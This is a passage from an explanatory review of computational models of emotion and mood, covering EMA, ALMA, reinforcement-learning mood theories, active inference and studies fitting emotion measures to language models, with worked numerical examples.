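*A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) describes EMA ("emotion and adaptation"), a model built to drive virtual humans in training simulations. EMA represents past events, possible actions and their expected results, with a probability and a utility attached to each. From these, the model appraises features such as how desirable a result is, how likely it is, who caused it and whether the agent can control it. An undesirable result that may still happen produces fear, and one that is certain produces distress. The emotion's strength depends on utility multiplied by probability.

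One of their scenarios, retold by Mahboub, Clément and colleagues (2009) in *Emotion*, is about a simulated doctor called Tom. His eleven-year-old patient, Jimmy, has inoperable cancer. Morphine would relieve Jimmy's pain but hasten his death, and his mother wants him to have it.

The following numbers are invented. Dr. Tom is sure that morphine would relieve the pain and values the relief at 6. He values a hastened death at −10 and puts its probability at 0.8. His fear therefore has a strength of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and giving morphine is worth 6 − 8 = −2. If doing nothing counts as zero, he refuses to give it.

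The fear then leads to coping, which in the model means whatever an agent does about an appraised situation. Problem-focused coping changes the world, for example by finding a different painkiller, while emotion-focused coping changes the agent's interpretation of the world. In the scenario, Dr. Tom lowers his estimate of the probability that morphine will hasten death, although he has learned nothing new about the drug. If the estimate drops to 0.5, his fear falls to 5, giving morphine is worth 6 − 5 = 1, and he agrees to the mother's request.

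Coping can also change goals. If he kept the probability at 0.8 but came to see an earlier death as less terrible, at −7, the morphine would be worth 0.4 and he would again agree. The prescription would be the same either way, so only asking him for the odds would show whether he had changed the probability or how bad he considered an earlier death.

In the first section's example, fear made a person's beliefs more pessimistic, but in EMA it gives the agent a reason to make its beliefs more optimistic. Both effects may occur in people, perhaps at different moments, but a model that includes both needs a rule for which one prevails. Without that rule, it could explain a shift in either direction after the fact.

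### Fading by the clock or by reinterpretation

If Dr. Tom's fear faded like the mood in the leaky integrator, with a forgetting factor of 0.8, it would fall from 8 to 6.4, then 5.1, then 4.1, even if his beliefs did not change.

In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) argue that appraisal is a single, fast and automatic process, and that emotions change mainly when perception and reasoning change the interpretation being appraised. On this account, the fear stays at 8 as long as Dr. Tom believes in the danger and drops as soon as he stops.

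Their illustration comes from an incident when a pigeon flew in through the window as they filmed actors for a study of gestures. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor raised her eyebrows in apparent surprise, looked afraid, stepped back and lifted an umbrella as if to hit the bird, lowered it, covered her mouth, and moved forward, smiling and expressing concern for the bird. In EMA's terms, she interpreted the event first as unexpected, then as a threat to herself, and then as a threat to the pigeon.

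Other theories can also explain the film. The psychologist Klaus Scherer holds that people appraise an event in a fixed order, beginning with its relevance and ending with its moral significance. Craig Smith and Leslie Kirby propose a fast appraisal based on memory that runs alongside a slow one based on reasoning. Marsella and Gratch concede that any model with several interacting processes, including theirs, can fit almost any sequence if its builders adjust how the processes interact, so the film illustrates their model but does not test it.

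A better test would give frightened people convincing news that the danger is over. If fear depends only on how people interpret their situation, it should end with the news, but if it also fades with time, some should remain. The ten-minute delay in Gneezy and Imas's anger experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, because people may have spent it thinking again about what had made them angry.

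### Comparing EMA with what people report

Gratch and Marsella had earlier compared EMA with a questionnaire study by Meinrad Perrez and Michael Reicherts, in which people imagined how they would respond to stressful situations that developed slowly. They describe the model's behaviour as consistent with those reports. But somebody who imagines losing a friend may predict their reaction from a theory of grief much like the one in the program.

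In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) compared how accurately rival appraisal models predicted the emotions people reported in situations that actually provoked emotion, and found clear differences between the models. Such comparisons are more informative than a single model's good fit, because many models predict that losing feels bad but differ on how the strength of the feeling should depend on the odds, or on how far the odds have just moved.

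Much work on virtual humans aims only for believable behaviour, which a character can produce with rules that no human mind uses.

### Moods as positions in a space

EMA's emotions come and go with particular events. In 2005, Patrick Gebhard built a layered agent called ALMA to give a character a mood as well. Its emotions last a short time, its mood changes more slowly and its personality stays fixed. Gebhard used a common scale from the psychologist Albert Mehrabian so that anger, hope and pity could all affect the same mood.

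Mehrabian's space has three axes, each from −1 to 1. Pleasure and arousal correspond to the valence and arousal of the first section. The third, dominance, is how far a person feels in control. Gebhard gave each emotion a position:

| Emotion | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Fear | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |

Anger and fear have nearly identical values for pleasure and arousal, and only dominance separates them. The signs of the three values define eight kinds of mood. Relaxed and hostile moods, for instance, both have positive dominance, but a relaxed mood has positive pleasure and negative arousal, while a hostile mood has negative pleasure and positive arousal.

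In ALMA, personality sets the position to which mood returns when nothing happens. Active emotions pull mood towards their average position, and if mood already lies beyond that position in the same direction, they push it further out. For example, a relaxed character at (0.4, −0.2, 0.3) might become angry. If we assume for simplicity that her mood covers a tenth of the remaining distance to anger at each step, she is still relaxed after two steps, at about (0.23, −0.05, 0.29). If further insults keep the anger going, arousal turns positive at the third step and pleasure turns negative at the sixth, when her mood becomes hostile. As in the leaky integrator, a run of small annoyances can therefore change the character's mood from one category to another when a single annoyance would not.

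From the third step to the fifth, however, pleasure, arousal and dominance are all positive, which Gebhard calls exuberant. A straight path from relaxed to hostile must cross either the exuberant region or the one he calls disdainful, unless pleasure and arousal change sign at the same moment. People who gradually lose their temper do not usually become exuberant first. The mood is weak at that point, so the label may not matter much to a character's behaviour, but the example shows that a convenient mood space can introduce transitions nobody observed.

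In EEGS, mood also changes how strongly an appraisal translates into each emotion, and makes emotions that match the mood more likely to become active. A character in a bad mood therefore reacts more strongly to the next annoyance, which worsens its mood further.

### A network of beliefs, goals and emotions

Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind Estimation and Prediction of State-of-Mind*, wanted a robot that could estimate what its user believes, wants and feels. In their model, beliefs, goals and emotions change within seconds or minutes. The model treats general knowledge, general preferences and personality as fixed because they change over months or years.

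The model is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes are quantities between −1 and 1 and whose links carry weights. For the goal, −1 means not wanting to do something at all, and 1 means wanting it a lot. Each changing quantity C(j) follows the rule

C(j, next) = h( Σ f·C(i) + Σ g·C(i) + α(j)·C(j) )

The first sum covers ordinary links from other quantities C(i), whose weight f may depend on the values of the two linked quantities. The second covers links whose weight g also depends on a third quantity. The factor α(j) is the share of the quantity's present value that carries over, like γ in the integrator, and h keeps the result within its permitted range.

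Emotions influence goals directly and beliefs through a bias, which is optimistic after positive emotions and pessimistic after negative ones. They have no direct link to action. A belief can cause an emotion by itself or in combination with a goal or preference. Personality strengthens or weakens these effects but produces no emotion of its own, since otherwise the person would feel that emotion all the time.

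In the worked example, someone considering an outdoor activity checks the weather forecast, forms a belief about the weather, and may become happy or sad. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad found that a bad forecast discourages people more than a good one encourages them, so in their simulations the link from belief to goal has a weight of 0.5 when the belief is negative and 0.1 when it is positive.

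Suppose the person starts with no preference, the belief stays fixed, and α for the goal is 0.5, chosen here for illustration. If we ignore all other links, a forecast of heavy rain (−1) moves the goal to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875, approaching −1. A forecast of bright sun (+1) moves it to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, approaching 0.2. If both forecasts had the same weight, the two paths would be mirror images.

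The strength of a person's goal sets the weight of the link from belief to emotion. Sunshine, for example, pleases somebody who badly wants to go hiking more than somebody who doesn't care. Trust in the forecast affects the belief itself. In the simulations, when the person thought the forecaster unreliable, their belief was less extreme than the forecast.

One simulated person began with the strongest wish to go out, although she generally disliked going out, and then saw a reliable forecast of very bad weather. She ended up slightly happy, with a goal of about −0.5. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad interpret this as a medium intention to go out despite the weather. But on their own scale, −0.5 means she does not want to go, which is also the more sensible prediction.

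### Fifteen people and 26 scenarios

To test the model, the researchers gave 15 people an online survey with 26 scenarios that varied the forecast, its accuracy or how much the person liked the activity. After each scenario, people reported their expectation of the weather, their goal and their emotion on five-point scales from −1 to 1. The researchers fitted the weights on about 70% of the scenarios and predicted the answers to the rest, repeating this with three different splits. They compared the full model with three reduced ones. The errors below are mean squared errors over all the held-out scenarios, where 0 is perfect and 4 is the worst possible.

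| Model | Belief | Goal | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.162 |
| Without general preferences and knowledge | 0.264 | 0.461 | 0.234 |
| With constant weights | 0.314 | 0.593 | 0.223 |
| With the same weights for everyone | 0.261 | 0.353 | 0.195 |

The full model has the lowest error in every column. The square roots of its errors are 0.47, 0.56 and 0.40, so a typical prediction was off by about one step on the five-point scale. Letting the weights vary helped most with goals. Fitting separate weights to each person helped much less, and in one of the three splits the model with shared weights predicted goals slightly better than the full model.

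A test on fifteen people can show that the model is workable, but not that this ranking would hold in a larger group. The held-out data contain 285 answers for each quantity, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, so two or three unusual people could reverse the smaller differences. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad give no margins of error.

They conclude that including emotions is essential for realistic estimates, but all four models included emotions. To support this conclusion, they would need to compare the models with a version in which emotion has no effect on beliefs or goals. They also don't compare the models with a simple benchmark, such as predicting that everyone will give the average answer.

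The survey also could not test how emotions change. Respondents gave one answer per scenario, which the researchers compared with the value at which the simulation settled. Two versions of the simulation that settled at the same value would have scored the same, even if one took a second to settle and the other an hour.

They also propose inferring emotions from behaviour. The robot predicts what a person would do based only on her beliefs and goals, and treats any departure from that prediction as a sign of emotion. If a friend does not smile back, it infers that she feels negatively about the person who smiled. This method has the same weakness as Yukalov and Yukalova's attraction factor, because the departure can have other causes. The friend may not have been looking. The survey did not test this step.

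### Emotion as a changing ranking of goals

In those agents, the effects of emotions come from programmers' choices or survey answers. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, instead have an agent learn these effects by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. They define an emotional preference as a set of weights on competing goals that changes with the situation, and do not claim that their agent feels anything.

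The agent lives on a grid of three by three squares with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy, and every action costs one. Fruit earns achievement points, batteries refill its energy, and asking for help ends the game. Training has two stages. The agent first learns how to act under any given weighting of achievement and energy. Then a separate network, which receives a reward only for each step the agent survives, learns which weights to set in each situation:

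w(t) = e( s(t) )

action(t) = the action with the highest w(t) · Q( s(t), action, w(t) )

Here s is the current situation, and Q lists how much of each goal an action is expected to bring in the long run. Suppose collecting fruit has Q values of 5 for achievement and −1 for energy, and collecting a battery has values of 0 and 8. With weights of 0.9 on achievement and 0.1 on energy, fruit scores 4.4 and the battery 0.8. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, fruit scores 0.2 and the battery 6.4.

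The learned weights typically favoured energy at the start and moved to achievement after the agent had collected a battery. When the weight was entirely on achievement, no batteries were left in 93% of cases. Liu and colleagues compared survival over 200,000 games:

| How the agent sets its priorities | Average steps survived | Average fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
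| Best fixed weights | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Written rule: seek energy while batteries remain | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

Changing priorities clearly worked better than fixed ones, but one line of code achieved most of the gain. The agent trained directly to survive lasted longest because it could learn any behaviour, while the network that sets the weights could only choose among behaviours from the first stage.

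In the notation of the first section, this agent has a response equation but no state equation for emotion. If it reaches the same square with the same energy and the same objects left, it sets the same weights whether the previous five steps went well or badly. Its priorities did tend to persist, with a full weight on energy lasting about three steps on average, but the situation also changes slowly, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this persistence does not establish emotional memory. Energy does carry over between steps, which makes the agent closer to Loewenstein's hungry person than to someone in a mood. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a hidden state z(t) that depends on z(t−1) and making the weights depend on it.

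### Fitting the happiness equation to language models

Language models produce sentences about feelings, though their design includes no equation for emotion. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a gambling task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI models since superseded. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, and rated its happiness from 0 to 100 after every two or three choices. The researchers fitted the happiness equation, which adds up recent rewards and prediction errors, giving less weight to older ones, and compared the results with those of 747 people.

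All four models gave higher ratings after gains than after losses. Their weights on sure rewards, expected rewards and prediction errors did not differ significantly from human ones. The forgetting factor rose from version to version, and it was higher in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in people, so past outcomes affected those two models' ratings for longer. All four models had a higher baseline rating than people.

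GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but this match can mislead because the parameters fitted to its choices were unlike theirs. A player who maximises expected winnings would gamble at a similar rate, on 55% of trials. The fitted weight on losses relative to gains, where 1 means that they count equally, dropped from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also chose more consistently than people.

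The similar weights in the happiness equation are even weaker evidence. A difference that is not significant may still be real if the study was too small to detect it, and 30 sessions with one model are repeated runs of the same system, not 30 individuals. The equation also describes only the ratings. A language model has learned from a lot of text in which people are pleased to win and sorry to lose, so it could produce human-like ratings by predicting what a person would say. It also has the past outcomes as text, so a high forgetting factor may only show that it uses more of that text.

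The fit therefore supports the claim that the ratings follow a pattern like the human one. It does not show that a quantity inside the model rises and falls as mood does, or that such a quantity affects the model's choices. Wang and colleagues note that they know little about the internal mechanisms.

### Inducing an emotion in a language model

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested directly whether emotion affects choices. They had language models write a short scene meant to evoke a particular emotion without naming it, and inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own situation. The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player makes 100 draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a draw and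 make a profit overall.

Before the game, each model rated the valence and arousal of the emotion as a check on the induction. Ratings for happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety fell in roughly the same regions as human ratings. Two of the six models rated anger and sadness almost the same, so the main experiments used the other four, all small open-weight models. Each ran under three agent designs that differed in how they used memory and reasoning, with 18 games for every combination.

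The comparison was a 2008 experiment by Marieke de Vries and colleagues, in which people in a happy mood improved faster early in the game. Induced emotion had no significant effect on the language models' performance on average. In most combinations of model and agent design, random variation between games outweighed any effect of emotion.

Anger did affect behavior in some combinations of model and agent design. With the simplest design, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a single deck about 11 draws earlier when angry, whereas GPT-oss-20b settled later. With a design that stores written lessons from past rounds, an angry GPT-oss-20b was more likely to stay with bad decks after a poor start. With four models, three designs and several measures, some differences will appear by chance. The 11-draw effect is unlikely to be one of them (p = 0.0003), but because it reversed in another model, it is weak evidence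 about anger in general.

A language model can therefore rate anger much as people do on the valence and arousal scales and still play as it would have played anyway. Unlike a human mood, which changes over time, the emotional scene stayed in the conversation unchanged from the first draw to the last, so the experiment could not show whether its influence fades or responds to wins and losses. Ho and colleagues propose testing this by adding, weakening or removing emotional memories after particular outcomes.

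## Theories of mood as a signal for learning and inference

Programmers gave the characters in the previous section moods to make them seem alive, but it is less obvious why people have moods. Incidental feelings can spoil unrelated decisions, and if moods had no other effect, natural selection should have weakened them.

One family of theories holds that mood summarizes recent experience in a way that helps a person learn or act. Depending on the theory, mood might track whether outcomes have been better than expected, whether the person's choices have turned out better than the alternatives would have, how much reward the person has received on average, or how well the person has been predicting events.

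### How a good mood can inflate a reward

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an expectation v for each option, and after each reward r it moves v part of the way towards r. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, added mood in two places. Prediction errors move mood, and mood changes how large the next reward seems:

felt reward = r · f^m

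δ = felt reward − v

v(next) = v + η_v · δ

h(next) = h + η_h · (δ − h)

m(next) = tanh( h(next) )

Here δ is the prediction error, and η_v and η_h are step sizes between 0 and 1. The fourth line is the averaging form of the leaky integrator, with prediction errors as its input. The function tanh maps h to a mood m between −1 and 1.

The parameter f sets the direction and strength of the bias. When f is 1, mood does not change how large a reward seems. When f is 2, a reward seems twice as large in the best possible mood and half as large in the worst. When f is below 1, the effect reverses, so a coin found just after a lottery win seems less valuable than usual. Eldar and Niv built the model to explain an experiment in which a big win or loss on a wheel of fortune changed how participants valued later small rewards, but only if they had described themselves as prone to unstable moods.

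Suppose a slot machine pays 1 every time, the player starts out expecting nothing and in a neutral mood, and both step sizes are 0.5. The table shows three successive rewards with the bias off (f = 1) and on (f = 2).

| Reward | Bias off: felt reward | Mood after | Expectation after | Bias on: felt reward | Mood after | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
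| Second | 1 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Third | 1 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 1.23 |

The first reward has the same effect in both cases because her mood is still neutral. It produces a prediction error of 1, which raises h to 0.5 and mood to 0.46. With the bias on, the second reward feels like 2 to the power 0.46, or 1.38. That is 0.88 more than the 0.50 she expected, and her expectation rises by half that difference, to 0.94.

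The machine pays 1 every time. With the bias off, her expectation approaches 1 from below and her mood gradually fades. With the bias on, she expects 1.23 after the third reward, the fifth reward feels slightly worse than she expected, and her mood is below zero after the seventh. By the ninth, her expectation has fallen below 1, so the next upswing can begin.

### When the swings never die out

In this example, each swing is smaller than the last. Eldar and Niv ran a version with a reward of 10 and step sizes of 0.1, repeated 500 times. The expectation settled quickly on the true value with f at 1, but expectation and mood both kept oscillating with f at 1.2.

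Their equations have a tipping point, at which

r · ln f = 1 + η_v / η_h

The left side is how much a small improvement in mood adds to the next felt reward. On the right, the 1 reflects the fading of mood, and the ratio reflects how fast expectations catch up. If the left side is larger, a good mood generates pleasant surprises faster than fading and learning can remove them, and the mood swings persist. For a reward of 10 and equal step sizes, this happens when f is above about 1.2.

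Because the reward r appears on the left side of the formula, whether a given bias f makes someone unstable depends on the units in which the modeller counts rewards. For a reward of 1, f would have to exceed about 7.4 to cause instability. Eldar and Niv made the bias multiply rewards so that it would work the same at any scale, but the rest of the loop still depends on scale, since prediction errors ten times larger push mood much closer to its ceiling.

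The swings also need an unexpected outcome to start them. A simulated person who already expects 10 and keeps receiving 10 has no prediction errors, so her mood stays flat however strong the bias is. Eldar and Niv connect this with observations that unexpected life changes precede episodes in bipolar patients. The swings also appeared when they removed the limits on mood, when they made the bias add to rewards instead of multiplying them, and when outcomes were random.

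Connecting this loop to bipolar disorder takes several more steps. Mood cycles usually unfold over months, but the equations don't specify how long one step lasts. Eldar and Niv also point out that mood need not be the cause. An unexpected outcome could separately change mood and how later outcomes seem, which would produce the same oscillations with mood as a by-product. It is also difficult to estimate f for one person from a short game.

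A single number between −1 and 1 also cannot describe someone who is manic and depressed at once. According to the review *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder*, early models of bipolar disorder often had this limitation, although such mixed features are common and clinically important. Most newer models use two state variables, such as positive and negative affect. Less extreme mood instability is far more common, affecting up to 14% of the general population according to *A Formal Theory of Mood Instability* (Zavlis et al., 2025). That paper simulates it with a framework that also builds on reinforcement learning.

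### Mood as a measure of whether things are improving

In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) argue that a bias which makes a constant reward seem to rise and fall is useful, because rewards in nature are rarely constant or independent of each other.

Their first case is an animal feeding from fruit trees. If the trees had nothing to do with each other, the best it could do would be to learn about each one separately. But rain makes fruit more plentiful on all of them at once, so a surprise at one tree is news about the next. An efficient learner would work out which trees share which causes, and that may be impossible when the number of causes is unknown. Eldar and colleagues propose a cheap substitute. The animal keeps a running average of recent surprises and adds it, as a bonus, to whatever it finds:

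m(next) = m + η′ · ( (r − v) − m )

v(next) = v + η · ( f·m + r − v )

Suppose the animal expects 4 fruits from every tree, rain has raised the true number to 6, both step sizes are 0.5 and f is 1. After visiting four trees once each, the animal expects 5 fruits from each tree if there is no bonus. With the bonus, it expects 5 from the first tree, 5.5 from the second, 5.75 from the third and 5.88 from the fourth, because its surprise at the first tree improves its mood and makes it learn faster about the others.

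This saving depends on the trees being related. If only the first tree had changed, the bonus would make the animal expect 4.5 from a second tree that still bore 4.

In the second case the change continues. Early signs of spring mean that there will probably be more food next week than this week. Suppose food grows by 1 unit a day and the animal's learning rate η is 0.2. An ordinary learner's estimate settles 5 units behind, because it closes a fifth of the gap each day, and a fifth of 5 units equals the daily growth. With the bonus and f at 1, mood settles at the size of the gap and doubles the correction, so the lag falls to 2.5 units. By the same rule, low mood in autumn makes the remaining food seem poorer than it is, and the animal's expectations fall in time for it to prepare for winter.

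Eldar and colleagues also derive the rule from the theory of optimal inference, by assuming that the average reward drifts at a speed that itself changes slowly. Under this assumption, the best estimate of that speed is a running average of recent prediction errors, which is why they call mood a representation of momentum. The best rule depends on how rewards change. When rewards are steady, the bonus only adds error, as it did for the slot machine player.

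The theory also suggests two ways for mood to go wrong. In one, a person learns more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones. For example, if a gamble pays 10 or nothing with equal chances, and the learning rate is 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, the person's expectation settles at 6.67 rather than 5. The average result then stays 1.67 below what she expects, so her mood is chronically low. Eldar and colleagues link this to findings that low serotonin function impairs learning from bad outcomes and is associated with both depression and risk taking. Most people instead have a mildly positive mood and are cautious about risk, which the model produces when they learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones.

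Mood can also reinforce itself. A bad mood makes results seem worse, which lowers mood further, until expectations are so low that ordinary results are pleasant surprises and mood starts to rise. According to Eldar and colleagues, this cycle could produce the alternating moods of bipolar disorder even when nothing in the outside world changes.

The equations for the fruit trees do not readily behave like this, though, because mood follows the difference between the real reward and the expectation. When a good mood inflates the expectation, real rewards immediately fall short of it and bring mood down. With step sizes of 0.2 for learning and 0.1 for mood, the swings die out unless f exceeds 14. The 2015 rule, in which mood responds to the reward as it felt, bias included, produces lasting oscillation much more easily. The model in which mood is a useful signal and the one in which it becomes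 unstable are therefore related but different, and evidence for one would not automatically support the other.

### Mood as integrated advantage

A prediction error is the difference between what a person got and what they expected, so it leaves out the results of options they turned down. A woman who can fish from two spots expects 5 fish from either. Today she catches 6 and is pleased. Then a friend comes back from the other spot with 10. Her prediction error is still +1, but most people in her position would now feel some regret.

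Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv dealt with this in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (2022). They borrowed a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action, which is how much better that action is than what the person does on average in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) = Σ π(a) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward from taking action a in situation s, and π(a) is the probability that the person takes that action. V(s) is therefore the long-run reward she can expect in that situation, given her habits. Mood is a leaky integral of advantages, so it tracks whether her recent actions have been better or worse than her usual ones.

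When the woman knows only her own catch, her best estimate of the advantage is the prediction error, +1, so the two theories agree. Once she hears her friend's news, she can calculate that, given her habits, the situation was worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. Her choice brought 6, so its advantage was −2. Regret theory makes the same comparison between the chosen and the rejected option, but here the result affects a state that lasts beyond the decision.

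The advantage also depends on the probabilities π. If she nearly always fishes at the spot she chose, say 90% of the time, the situation was worth 6.4 and the advantage was only −0.4. If she goes there 10% of the time, the situation was worth 9.6 and the advantage was −3.6. She would therefore regret a bad outcome much more after departing from habit than after following it. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller found this pattern in the 1980s, when people judged that a driver robbed by a hitchhiker would feel more regret if he hardly ever gave lifts. The same reasoning applies to the tendency to regret actions more than failures to act, if the person usually does nothing.

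A theory based on prediction errors could add a separate term for regret, as Mellers and her colleagues did in 1999, but integrated advantage explains surprise, regret and the influence of habit with a single quantity.

Bennett and his co-authors also propose that mood could speed up learning in the way momentum does in machine learning. Momentum is a common method of speeding up training in which each adjustment carries over part of the previous one. Suppose each signal to change a behaviour has size 1, the basic step is 0.1 and 0.8 of the last adjustment carries over. If the signals all point the same way, successive adjustments are 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30, approaching 0.5, so the learner changes quickly. If the signals alternate between +1 and −1, the adjustments are 0.10, −0.02, 0.08 and −0.03, so much of the noise cancels out and the learner changes little.

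Proper momentum requires a separate memory for each behaviour the agent might change. Mood is a single number for all of them, so it can only approximate momentum, by strengthening whatever the person is doing while things are going well. The approximation is good when the person's recent actions resemble the present one. When they do not, mood will, for example, strengthen a habit of eating at a mediocre restaurant after a good week at work.

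In the simulations, agents that used mood in this way learned the best actions faster than agents without it, notably in environments that were complex or had random rewards. This shows that such a mood would be useful in the simulated environments, but it doesn't establish that human mood works this way. People's moods might follow advantage without affecting how they learn, or people might learn with momentum through a process unrelated to how they feel.

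### Mood as readiness to approach or avoid

An animal can also use a lasting mood before it has learned anything about the particular thing in front of it. In *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013) consider an animal that must decide whether to approach another animal as prey or flee from it as a predator. Threats tend to cluster in time, so an animal that has met several predators lately has reason to expect another.

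The drift-diffusion model has one threshold for approaching another animal and one for avoiding it. The probability that the other animal is a predator is p, and the value of the deciding animal's life, measured by its prospects of reproducing, is V.

| The other animal is | Approach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | V plus the value of the meal, which shrinks with delay | V |
| A predator | 0 | V times the chance of escaping, which shrinks with delay |

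Waiting brings better evidence, but an animal that decides slowly may lose its meal or its life. The best positions for the two decision thresholds depend on p, V, the size of the prey, and the speeds of both predators and prey. These five quantities affect the decision only through those positions, so an animal could store just the two positions and decide as well as if it had stored all five quantities.

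Trimmer and colleagues then convert the two thresholds into a mood. A low threshold for approach counts as a strong tendency to seek rewards, and a low threshold for avoidance as a strong tendency to escape harm. Valence is the difference between the two tendencies, and arousal is their sum, apart from a constant. As predators become more likely, the optimal mood shifts towards low valence and high arousal, which resembles fear. At very high or very low values of p, one threshold drops to zero, and the animal flees or approaches without waiting for evidence. When other animals are slow, waiting for evidence is worthwhile over a wider range of p.

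One counterintuitive prediction is that an animal in worse condition should have a more positive mood, because it has less to lose by approaching. Suppose the animal must decide immediately, p is the probability that approaching kills it, and V is the value of its future if it survives. Approaching is then worth (1 − p)(V + meal) and avoiding is worth V, so the animal should approach whenever p is below meal / (V + meal). If the meal is worth 2, a well-fed animal with V at 10 should approach when p is below 17%, and a starving animal with V at 3 should approach when p is below 40%.

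In Trimmer and colleagues' model, hunger raises valence, although hungry people do not usually report being in a good mood. Valence here measures readiness to act, which need not feel pleasant, and they leave open whether their two dimensions resemble felt moods more than superficially. They also point out that one bad experience can push mood both ways. An animal that flees and misses a meal learns that the place is dangerous, which lowers valence, but it also becomes hungrier, which raises it.

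The model has a response equation but no state equation. It assumes that past experience has set the mood correctly but does not describe how. Its two dimensions also cannot fully separate fear from anger. Trimmer and colleagues think this would take at least one more dimension, for the longer-term effects of decisions on others.

### Mood as average return on effort

Momentum theories predict that a person who gets used to a better life will return to a neutral mood. Mathias Pessiglione, Roeland Heerema, Jean Daunizeau and Fabien Vinckier built a model with a different prediction in *Origins and Consequences of Mood Flexibility* (2023). In their model, MAGNETO, mood is an estimate of how much acting pays in general. Each time the agent acts, it updates this estimate with the reward it obtained and the effort it spent. A stripped-down version of the rule is

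m(next) = m + η · ( reward − effort − m )

If every foraging trip brings in 5 and uses up 3, mood rises to 2. It stays there as long as the trips yield that net gain, even after they become predictable, because the agent never subtracts the gain it expected.

Mood then biases the decision whether to go out. If an opportunity looks worth 2 and would cost 3, an agent without moods stays at home, but an agent with a mood of 2 goes because it treats a good season as evidence that the opportunity is better than it looks. In simulations across a wide range of settings, agents with flexible moods did better than agents whose mood was always neutral. The benefit was largest when rewards and costs were correlated over time, as they are across seasons.

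With more extreme settings, some agents developed something like illness, with short manic episodes in which they foraged incessantly and long depressive ones in which they did nothing. The episodes may differ in length because, under the model's rule, mood changes only when the agent acts. A manic agent acts all the time, so it soon learns that many of its trips fail, while an agent in a very low mood stays at home and doesn't learn when conditions have improved.

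Eldar and colleagues also note that severe low moods are more common than severe high ones, but they suggest a different explanation, that bad moods may bias perception more strongly. If inaction keeps the mood low, getting a depressed person to do rewarding things should help even before they expect to enjoy them. But if biased perception keeps it low, the same activities should bring little relief until the bias weakens.

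### Feeling as information about one's own predictions

These theories all start from reward, whereas active inference, a framework developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from prediction. In this framework, an organism has a model of what causes its sensations, and it perceives and acts in ways that keep those sensations close to what the model predicts.

The quantity that the organism reduces is free energy, a score for how badly its model accounts for what it senses. It has two parts:

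free energy = surprise + error in the current belief

Surprise is the negative natural log of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, so an event assigned a 50% chance has a surprise of 0.69 and one assigned a 5% chance has a surprise of 3.0. The second part measures how far the organism's current belief is from the best belief its model and the evidence allow. For a perfect reasoner, this part would be zero and only surprise would remain.

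In this framework, a desire is a kind of expectation. An animal's model predicts that it will be fed, so hunger counts as surprising, and eating removes the surprise. Defenders use the same idea to answer the objection that an organism that disliked surprise would do best to sit in a dark room forever. They reply that an animal whose model predicts food and company would soon find their absence very surprising.

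In *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (2013), Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed that how pleasant a feeling is depends on how fast free energy is falling:

valence(t) = − (rate of change of free energy at t)

Suppose a visitor is learning to use a foreign city's metro, and free energy consists only of its first part. On her first day, she would have given what happens a 5% chance, on her second 10% and on her third 50%. Her free energy falls from 3.0 to 2.3 to 0.7, so her valence is positive on the second day (+0.7) and higher on the third (+1.6), although she still finds half of what happens puzzling. If engineering works then close her line and the chance drops back to 10%, her valence falls to −1.6. Once she has learned all there is to learn, her free energy stops changing and her valence is zero. Joffily and Coricelli also used the rate at which the change in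 free energy speeds up or slows down to distinguish hope, fear, relief and disappointment.

In one theory, valence controls how fast a person learns. When events increasingly violate her expectations, valence is negative and she learns faster, because her old beliefs appear to have become unreliable. When events increasingly fit her expectations, valence is positive and she learns more slowly. Valence therefore changes how much weight she gives any piece of evidence, whether or not the evidence is welcome.

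In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Casper Hesp, Ryan Smith and colleagues (2021) connected valence with precision, the reliability that an agent attributes to a belief or a source of information. Statisticians define precision as 1 divided by the variance, so a bathroom scale whose readings typically vary by half a kilogram has a precision of 4, and one whose readings vary by 5 kilograms has a precision of 0.04. Hesp and colleagues focused on the precision of the agent's model of its own actions, or how much it trusts its plans to turn out as predicted. In their account, the agent infers how it feels from this trust, and feeling good means that its way of acting has been working.

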